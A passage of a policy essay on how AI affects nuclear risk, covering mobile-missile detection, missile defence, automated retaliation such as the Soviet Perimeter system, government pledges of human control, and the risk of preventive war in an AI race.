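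China could escape this dilemma by keeping armed missiles on the road at all times, as Russia does with some of its own, but this makes an accident or theft more likely. It could also launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Winter-Levy mentions other precautions that have drawbacks, such as driving launchers faster or letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. A state that still thought its weapons were vulnerable might use a few early in a war, before it lost them.

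Secrecy makes such fears hard to calm. A fleet of submarine-hunting drones would be visible, but a government could secretly improve its analysis of data it already has. Its rivals would have to guess whether it had done so, and a government that lacked the capability could not easily prove it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that both technical progress and beliefs about it affect the nuclear risks that countries take.

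An attacker can also trust its own software too much. The US Air Force tested a program that had learned to recognise a single missile seen from an angle. When the test images showed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. If the same error occurred in a search for 100 launchers, commanders would expect to miss ten but would miss 75.

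Because a first strike must succeed almost perfectly, leaders have a good reason not to launch one. The other side may still worry that they will, so this requirement protects less well against panic than against a calculated attack.

### Missile defence

Missile defence, which the ABM Treaty once restricted, adds to this fear. In the earlier example, where every missile carried three warheads, A's first strike left B with about four missiles, or 12 warheads. If A could shoot down three-quarters of incoming warheads, only three of the 12 would get through. If B attacked first with all 300 warheads, 75 would get through, even if A never ran out of interceptors. A's leaders might therefore think the defence was good enough if they planned to strike first, even though it could not protect A from a full attack, and B's leaders would have to consider that.

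In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence system, now called Golden Dome. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* reports that Congress identified close to $24 billion to begin work on it in fiscal year 2026, including a layer in space. Supporters can cite Israel's experience. *Shielding the Skies* (Brunner, 2025) reports that Israel and its allies shot down around three-quarters of the roughly 300 ballistic missiles that Iran fired in two attacks in 2024. But Israel is small, and Iran's missiles flew much shorter distances than missiles crossing the Arctic towards the United States would. Nuclear warheads also leave far less room for failure. If 12 were fired at cities and the defender had a 99% chance of stopping each one, it would still have an 11% chance of losing at least one city.

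AI could predict a missile's path, help tell warheads from decoys and perhaps make interceptors cheaper. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Decoys could reverse that. If each missile released ten decoys indistinguishable from the warhead, the defender would need 11 interceptors per missile, costing $1.1 million.

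How well AI could recognise decoys is uncertain, because rivals have strong reasons to hide their decoys and could mislead observers during missile tests to spoil the training data. Rivals could also avoid the defences by using hypersonic gliders, which spend most of their flight in the upper atmosphere at 40 to 50 kilometres. The interceptors that now protect the United States cannot hit anything below 100 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran argue that these gliders could therefore strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain.

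Building a system like Golden Dome would take years and be visible to Russia and China, so they would have time to respond. In February 2022, nearly three years before Trump's order, they issued a joint statement denouncing American plans to combine global missile defence with precise conventional weapons capable of "disarming strikes". Whether or not the United States has such plans, missile defence gives both countries a reason to reject limits on their own weapons.

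### When verification also finds targets

Hidden mobile missiles are the most plausible case in which verification might need AI, but software that could count them without the owner's help would also produce a list of targets. Anyone who considers this software a benefit of AI must also take into account the fear it causes.

Fetter and Sankaran note that better satellite coverage would also make it harder for anyone to build up forces in secret. The question is whether rules could preserve that benefit while making the data less useful for an attack.

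A limit on image resolution would probably fail because it would hinder inspectors more than targeters. Inspectors need very sharp images to count the re-entry vehicles on a missile, but targeters can find a launcher in less detailed images because it is one of the largest vehicles on the road. Lower resolution might, however, make decoys more convincing.

Delaying the release of satellite images is more promising. A day-old photograph of 50 launchers still proves that 50 exist, but a launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be 720 kilometres away. Covering the area within that distance would take about 57,600 warheads, nearly five times as many as exist in the world. Delay could therefore work for a commercial satellite company or an international inspection body, but it could not restrain the United States, Russia or China, which would still get pictures at once from their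 own satellites. AI could also learn from old images where launchers usually hide, so delay would give less protection as the software improved.

The safest arrangement would be scheduled displays like the ones Morić and Korda proposed, because the owner decides what the other side sees. A treaty could allow netting and decoys on patrol but ban them during the count. It could also forbid either side to follow a launcher back to its hiding place, though nobody could verify compliance with that ban. The more a government relied on AI to find launchers without the owner's consent, the less any rule could keep the results from the people who choose its targets.

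## Automated retaliation and agreements to keep humans in control

Even if a state hides its missiles well enough for them to survive an attack, it may be unable to retaliate, because the attack might kill everyone who can give the order. One solution is to automate retaliation, which could deter an attack on the country's leaders but could also remove the people who might catch a mistake. Governments have begun to promise that people will stay in control, but have said little about what that means.

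### Why a state might automate

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 40% chance of killing a country's leaders and cutting their lines to the missile crews, and that nobody would then retaliate. The chance of retaliation is 60%. An automatic system that worked nine times out of ten when the leaders were dead would raise that chance to 96%. Leaders who trusted the system would also have less reason to launch on warning, since they could wait to see whether an attack was real without losing the ability to retaliate.

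Automated retaliation may add little deterrence, because few attackers would accept even a 60% chance of losing their cities. A government can also get much of the benefit without automation by naming successors, scattering command posts or leaving orders with submarine captains.

Automation might also make other nuclear threats more believable. If a country threatens to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, its opponent may doubt the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who gave the launch decision to a computer would do much the same, because the computer would act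 regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked in these steps:

1. Someone activated the system.
2. Sensors that measured radiation, ground movement and air pressure looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
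3. If they found any, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system gave the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was therefore semi-autonomous. It automated the transfer of authority, but a person still had to launch the missiles. The protection this gave is uncertain, because an officer who saw evidence of nuclear explosions and could not reach Moscow would have had little reason to hesitate. Russia may still use some form of the system today.

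Perimeter would have been less vulnerable to false alarms than a computer connected directly to early-warning satellites. The sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 could not have triggered Perimeter, because there were no explosions to detect. However, an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might have triggered it.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand". One argument for such systems is that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders less time to respond. McGuire, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the United States has already planned extensively for an attack on its leaders, and that removing human decisions would add a lot of risk for little benefit. In his view, Russia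 automated because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order.

### Testing automated threats

No country is known to have used an automated nuclear threat to get its way in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces in Estonia.

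In one version, Putin kept control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system would launch them automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

In the first two experiments, different members of the public read different versions. The versions in the first experiment stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Those in the second left this out, partly because a real system might have an override. In the third experiment, each Member of Parliament (MP) read both versions in random order.

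| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO intervened? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make participants less willing to intervene? | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make a mistaken launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant effect |

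In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when it was not. Automation did not make them significantly more likely to support higher military spending, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarmed them.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" but conclude that automation could help a state intimidate others. They do not recommend using automation this way, but they warn that governments should prepare for rivals to try it.

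The MPs' answers fit the theory badly. Automation was supposed to make them back down by making the threat more believable. They did become less willing to intervene, but they didn't find the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about what a computer would do, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

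The scenario also removed a major obstacle by having British and American intelligence confirm the order. A real leader would have to convince opponents that the system was on and that nobody could turn it off. That would be difficult because a government could secretly keep an override in its software.

### The cost of losing the last check

For a rough comparison, suppose NATO has a 50% chance of intervening in the Estonian scenario and Putin would carry out an ordinary threat 10% of the time, so the chance of nuclear use is 5%. If automating the threat cuts the chance of intervention by nine points, as in the MPs' answers, but the computer always fires when NATO intervenes, the chance of nuclear use rises to at least 41%.

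False alarms raise the total to about 43%. At the rate in the earlier warning example, one false alarm per 1,000 days, a system left on for 30 days has about a 3% chance of firing when NATO has done nothing. Automation would lower the risk only if it cut the chance of intervention from 50% to about 2%, far more than it did in any of the experiments. AI that eliminated false alarms would bring the total down only to 41%, because most of the risk comes from the system working as intended.

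An override would reduce the danger, but it would also make the threat less believable if opponents knew about it. Even if the override were secret, opponents would have reason to suspect it existed and might call the bluff. The trade-off is less severe for a system like Perimeter, because such a system does nothing until a nuclear explosion has apparently occurred.

Automated systems can also fail faster than people can react. In 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a government could not take back a nuclear strike.

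### What governments have promised

When McGuire suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials thought the idea was odd. In 2022, the United States became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to adopt such a policy, and Britain and France soon followed. The American and Chinese governments then spent about two years working towards a shared one-sentence statement, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed on 16 November 2024.

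| Commitment | What it covers | Its force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Nearly the same wording | National policy |
| United States and China, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same sentence in each government's account of a meeting |
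| US defence law for fiscal year 2025 | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions | American law |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not legally binding |

The American law is section 1638 of the annual defence act, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. On ChinaTalk with McGuire, Vaddi noted that Congress also referred to "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions. This wording might require people to act at several points in the chain of command, not just the president. Congress also supported using AI to combine sensor data and intelligence.

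According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and Russia has not. In 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department still required a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement does not necessarily confirm the broader promise to keep a human in the loop for everything that informs the decision.

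The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, in which the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they would ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

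Their reasons differed. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France complained that the resolution ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. It mentioned benefits for verification and disarmament, but not for command systems. Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow, because AI could increase nuclear risk in other ways.

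Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution while keeping their own promises of human control, so voting against it did not necessarily mean supporting letting machines launch nuclear weapons. But the vote does suggest that these governments dislike having other countries write the rules. The American delegation said a separate 2025 resolution on military AI could lead to centralised global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

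The subject was due to return to the General Assembly in its 2026 session. On 4 December 2026, 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported a similar appeal from 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons can keep the issue on the agenda but cannot change how nuclear-armed states build their systems.

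### What the promises leave open

A president could make the final decision and still have little control over it. Suppose software rates a warning as 98% likely to be real, rules out two of five possible responses as impractical and recommends one of the other three, which the president approves two minutes later. This would satisfy the American-Chinese statement, even though software had shaped nearly everything the president knew. Automation bias would make it harder for the president to object to the recommendation.

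Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warned in September that AI could change what commanders believe and speed up their decisions, including through systems outside nuclear command (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). He considers this kind of influence potentially more dangerous than giving AI launch authority. He called the 2024 statement an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi would turn it into concrete measures. In the Shenzhen declaration two months later, the governments promised only a general dialogue on nuclear risks.

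AI can also influence nuclear decisions long before a crisis. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The association's director, Kimball, worries that faster work could weaken human oversight of both war plans and decisions. If software helped write the plans, a president choosing among them in a crisis might not know which options it had left out.

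Even the basic terms for human control are unclear. "Human in the loop" usually means that a system waits for a person's approval, while "human on the loop" means that it acts unless a person stops it. If a distracted officer did nothing during a two-minute window to intervene, the first kind of system would not launch, but the second would. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that governments understand human control differently and have not defined which actions it must cover.

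It is also unclear what happens after the first decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks a human must make that first decision, but expects AI to make many decisions once nuclear war has begun, possibly including further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan, after which autonomous weapons already near the enemy find and attack targets on their own. The United States has no such nuclear weapons now, but a promise to keep humans in control would allow them if it covered only the president's first approval.

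Finally, states cannot inspect each other's code the way they can count each other's silos. Nuclear command software is among a government's most closely guarded secrets because an enemy who studied it might learn how to deceive or disable it. Even if inspectors found that a program needed human approval to launch, the host could install a different version after they left.

### Making human control practical

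The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) recommends that governments turn the general promise to keep humans in control into specific requirements. Su and colleagues propose safety standards, reliability tests and oversight, along with talks to identify which features of AI systems nuclear-armed states find most destabilising.

A testing standard should cover both the software and the people using it. For example, a government could replay past false alarms and secretly insert wrong recommendations into exercises to see whether officers rejected them. If officers rejected 60 out of 60 wrong recommendations, the government could be 95% confident that they would accept fewer than 5% of similar ones. Showing this would be much easier than proving that a warning system gives only one false alarm in a million days, although officers might behave differently in a real crisis.

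Governments could also carry out fail-safe reviews of their own systems, one of the policies in Williams and colleagues' survey. Reviewers would examine, for instance, what happens if a data feed fails, an intruder changes a message or an update makes the software report higher confidence. Governments would not need to share the findings with rivals. Independent auditors with security clearances could check that the military had fixed the problems and that nobody had changed the software since the last test.

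Foreign audits would be much harder. A state could publish a hash of its approved software, as in Patton and Podvig's scheme for missile silos, and later show trusted inspectors a program that matched the hash. But the inspectors would still not know whether the command post was running that program.

Notifications would reveal less. A state could tell its rivals which parts of its command system used AI and who had to approve each step, or warn them if a software failure had mistakenly put its bombers on alert. The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to voluntarily share information about their safeguards, as far as national security allows. These statements would be hard to check, and too much detail could help an attacker.

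Limits on particular functions would be clearer than a general promise of human control. States could agree that no computer may order a launch, that software may not remove options before a leader sees them, or that a person must approve each nuclear strike. McGuire would probably also accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. But the United States and Russia have resisted rules for autonomous weapons in general. Their opposition helped weaken an agreement reached at UN talks in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

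### Whether AI would depend on arms control

If AI tools lower nuclear risk only when rivals agree on how to use them, AI depends on arms control and cannot replace it. The missile-counting software, for example, could work only under a treaty. People who support AI because they think governments can't agree on treaties would then have to explain why governments could agree on rules for AI. These rules may be harder to verify than limits on missiles, and so far the United States and China have agreed on only one sentence, which says that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

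The main reply is that each state could use AI safely without an agreement. No government wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a reason to test its software and keep people in charge whatever its rivals do. The United States adopted its policy in 2022, two years before China made its promise. A speaker in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) argues that people tend to learn to use new technology safely. On this view, AI in nuclear command might be dangerous at first and become less so with experience.

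This is a good reply for some uses. A country that added AI to its early-warning system, tested it well and kept launch decisions with people could reduce its own false alarms without anyone else's consent. The reply is less convincing as a general claim about learning. People often learn from accidents, but one accident in nuclear command could be catastrophic, so they would have to learn mostly from exercises and near misses.

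Good practice in one country also doesn't prevent a rival's mistakes. McGuire, who wants AI throughout American nuclear command, acknowledges that accident-prone systems elsewhere would be very bad for the United States. A government might weaken its own safeguards if it thought an automated threat would help it win a crisis. Unilateral good practice could make some AI tools worth having without an agreement, but a country that relied on it alone would still be at risk from its rivals' systems.

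## Competition over AI as a cause of nuclear danger

Even if every government kept AI out of its nuclear command system, competition to build the most powerful AI could still raise the risk of nuclear war. A country might attack a rival's data centres because it feared what the rival was building there. Militaries might deploy AI in their conventional forces before testing it properly, for fear that an enemy would deploy it first. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not prevent either.

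### How fear of a rival's AI could lead to an attack

The argument that an AI race could cause a war has five steps:

1. Country B comes to believe that country A's AI will give A a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world.
2. A promises not to use this advantage, but B doesn't believe the promise because nobody could enforce it afterwards.
3. B expects its position to get worse, since A's AI will improve and A will protect it better.
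4. B therefore sabotages or attacks A's AI projects while it still can.
5. A retaliates, and the conflict grows until one of them threatens to use nuclear weapons, or does.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to general AI. They consider such a war particularly plausible if countries cannot credibly promise not to dominate one another.

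Suppose, with invented figures, that B's leaders see a 30% chance that A will dominate them and think sabotage would cut this to 10%. If they rate the loss from domination at 100, sabotage is worth 20 to them. If they rate the loss from nuclear war at 400, sabotage looks worthwhile as long as it has less than a 5% chance of causing one. Now suppose A will move its computers underground next year, after which sabotage would cut the chance of domination only to 25%. Sabotage would then be worth 5, and B's leaders would accept at most a 1.25% chance of nuclear war. Leaders who put the chance of nuclear war at 3% would sabotage A's AI this year but not next year, so A's preparations to protect its AI could provoke an attack.

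The first step is doubtful, since AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible soon. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a perfect missile shield would not free A from the fear of retaliation, because B could smuggle small nuclear weapons into A's cities or send them into its ports on underwater drones. If A still could not safely invade or coerce B, B would have much less reason to attack first. But hiding nuclear weapons in foreign cities would risk theft or accident.

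Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Americans in the 1950s feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but the fears helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis, according to a June 2026 essay from AI Frontiers. Mueller therefore advises the country leading the AI race not to exaggerate what AI could do for its armed forces. However, companies looking for investors have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

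Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from three scenarios that the probability of a preventive war is low in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on general AI than to stop a rival from gaining one, so the attacker might be the leader in the race. Even a low probability could matter. If the chance of a preventive attack were 1% a year and one attack in ten led to nuclear use, the race would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly nuclear risk, which is twice the superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe from all causes.

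### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, its rivals would sabotage the project. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack, the sabotage would be intended to disable the project before it succeeded.

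*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the main activity to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and might improve very quickly. Rivals would start with mild sabotage and escalate only if the project continued. Supporters also want governments to discuss limits in advance, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

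Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

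Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence of this kind slows AI development. But the same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Most such conflicts might stay well below nuclear war, since Delaney considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes. However, the two most extreme options on Delaney's list are a strike on AI facilities with small nuclear weapons and a set of nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. These estimates are one researcher's judgements about unprecedented events, but they show that sabotage could fail dangerously even if the reasoning behind it is mostly right.

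### Whether the threat would be stable

Satellites can find data centres, but AI progress also depends on algorithms, which satellites cannot see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a recursion in any year. Suppose also that spies would detect it 80% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. About 30% of their alarms would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually sabotage a harmless project, and would still miss a fifth of the real cases.

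Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Analysts would then have far longer to check an alarm than officers watching for missiles do. The reply fails if progress is much faster or if spies cannot detect the decisive work.

Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious line that a rival must not cross. Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can also deter, and that an early, limited attack can show a rival where the line is. That may be true, but such an attack could also start a war, because a government whose data centres suddenly failed might not know whether this was a warning or the beginning of a larger attack.

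Sabotage also becomes harder if a country spreads its computing among many sites or buries it. Today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily, but this may change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that a system of mutual threats is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. If mild sabotage stopped working, a frightened state would have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Countries could avoid this by staying open to inspection and cyberattack, but rivals could then steal the technology more easily.

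Hendrycks and Khoja's best defence is that the race itself causes these dangers, and that frightened states would attack with or without an agreed system. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. This argument is a good reason to plan for such crises, and it also means that the strategy's supporters, like its critics, expect a race to superintelligence to make conflict more likely.

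Other researchers want to reduce the fear without relying on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States concentrate on withstanding whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop. A country that expects to survive such weapons has less reason to attack before a rival develops them.

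### Pressure to move too fast

A race could also raise nuclear risk without anyone attacking a data centre. RAND has studied the competition between the United States and China as a possible prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the idea with these payoffs, where a higher number is better:

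| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gains by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2 when each could have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture is wrong because racing is dangerous even for the winner. Suppose this danger subtracts 1.5 points from the value of racing. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 each country gets if both hold back. If both race, each gets 0.5, which is still more than the 0 a country gets for holding back alone. Each country should therefore hold back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Better ways to check on a rival could then end the race without either country having to act against its own interests.

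Armies face a similar choice when deciding how long to test their targeting software. Two more years of testing would make it safer, but an enemy might use its own untested version in the meantime. Ford warned that targeting software could help turn a conventional war nuclear.

There is good evidence that the United States is moving hastily. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its priority AI projects to report progress every month and hold their first demonstrations within six months. It gave each military department and combatant command 30 days to choose at least three more projects to speed up. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memo as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend. Inkstick's *The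 Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the Pentagon measures success by how quickly it adopts new technology rather than how reliably the technology works. The memo shows that the department is willing to accept more risk, but it does not show which tests anyone has skipped.

Governments have been more careful with nuclear command. According to the June AI Frontiers essay, a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Public requests might leave out the most secret projects, but the result is consistent with the low priority the Pentagon gives to nuclear uses of AI.

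Trump and Xi may also have extended the idea of human control beyond nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

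So countries are mostly rushing AI into their conventional forces and are more cautious about using it in their nuclear ones. That is better than the reverse, but a conventional war could still escalate to nuclear war.

### Why the race may add less danger than it seems

The United States, China and Russia were rivals long before they competed over AI. They could fight over Taiwan or Ukraine even if nobody built another AI model, and might bomb each other's data centres during such a war for ordinary military reasons. An estimate of the danger from the AI race should include only the risk that the race adds.

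Armed forces also take a long time to absorb new technology. Perry World House argues that they gain an advantage mainly by building it into their training, doctrine and routines. A laboratory breakthrough would therefore not give a country a superior army overnight, and its rivals would have time to respond, which weakens the case for attacking early. However, the Pentagon is trying to shorten the delay, and a rival that feared permanent inferiority might not wait to see whether it succeeded.

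In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because the most dangerous period is when nobody knows how powerful a rival's AI will be. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, since competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, because a fast, secret race would leave the uncertainty in place and give leaders less time to deal with it.

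### Whether AI talks could revive nuclear talks

Shared worry about AI might also bring governments together. In a project launched in November 2026, Perry World House argues that this worry has already produced modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. It thinks governments may find more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. Because private companies develop much of the AI technology, some of their safety standards and testing methods are already public. Governments could refer to these in an agreement without revealing secret programmes.

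Recent diplomacy gives this some support. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, although their governments were not negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests using concern about AI to strengthen older measures. Governments could test hotlines regularly, add AI incidents to their crisis procedures, and notify each other of exercises with autonomous weapons. The commentary also recommends de-alerting because AI may leave leaders less time to decide.

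Limits on AI itself would be much harder to agree on. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see economic secrets as well as military ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that inspectors have no accepted way to determine whether an AI system is dangerous, though they have one for counting missiles. Hotlines and notifications avoid most of this difficulty because they do not require software inspections.

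Talks that reduced only the dangers AI had created would leave nuclear risk no lower than it would have been without AI. To lower it further, they would also have to reduce older risks, for instance by giving China and the United States a hotline that both answered in a crisis. They have not done so yet. Even if they did, the reduction would come from worry about AI, which governments can act on without building more powerful systems.

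### Which costs count against which kind of AI

A risk should count against a tool only if giving up the tool would reduce that risk. A country is unlikely to bomb a data centre to stop a rival from using AI to tell glare from a missile launch in satellite images, so the risk of preventive attack is not a reason to reject AI early warning.

| Source of danger | Counts against a narrow tool for warning or verification? | Counts against the race to build the most powerful AI? |
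|---|---|---|
| Preventive attacks on AI projects | No | Yes |
| Untested AI in conventional forces | No | Yes, as far as the race hurries it |
| Errors in the tool itself | Yes | Only if the race cut short its testing |
| Fear that software can find hidden missiles | Yes, if the tool could help find them | Yes |
| Older hostility between nuclear powers | No | No, except for what the race adds |

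Buying a missile-warning tool that runs on the newest general-purpose model would help pay for the AI race. A rival also could not easily tell whether the tool's data centre was being used to watch for missiles or to train a more powerful system. A small program built for one task avoids both problems.

The same rule applies to benefits. Suppose the race adds 0.10 percentage points to the yearly nuclear risk, and one country could remove only a fifth of this by dropping out, because the others would continue. Its decision to stay in the race then adds 0.02 points to the risk. If an AI warning system lowered the risk by 0.03 points, that reduction would not count as a benefit of the race, because the country could build the system without racing. To justify the race on nuclear grounds, its defenders would have to find a reduction of more than 0.02 points that only more powerful AI could achieve.

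## What general AI might add that treaties and present tools cannot

The most ambitious argument for developing advanced AI to lower nuclear risk is political. General AI might help rivals trust each other or settle the disputes that lead to war, while better image analysis or early warning cannot make governments want a treaty. Whether general AI could help in these ways depends on why states fight.

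### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides sometimes fight when war is costly and some peaceful deal should leave both better off. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A on average and 30 to B, so both should prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

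One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff or conceal. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct this mistake because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. In the example, if A thinks it would win 90% of the time and B thinks A would win only 50%, A will demand at least 80 and B will offer at most 60.

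States may also be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no one to enforce a truce, neither can rely on it. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A would win 90% of the time by striking first, it needs at least 80 to prefer peace to attacking. If B would win 60% of the time by striking first, it needs at least 50. Those shares add up to 130, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both.

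A shift in power creates a similar problem. If A is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. B may fight now because it fears having to accept worse terms later, even if it does not expect A to attack.

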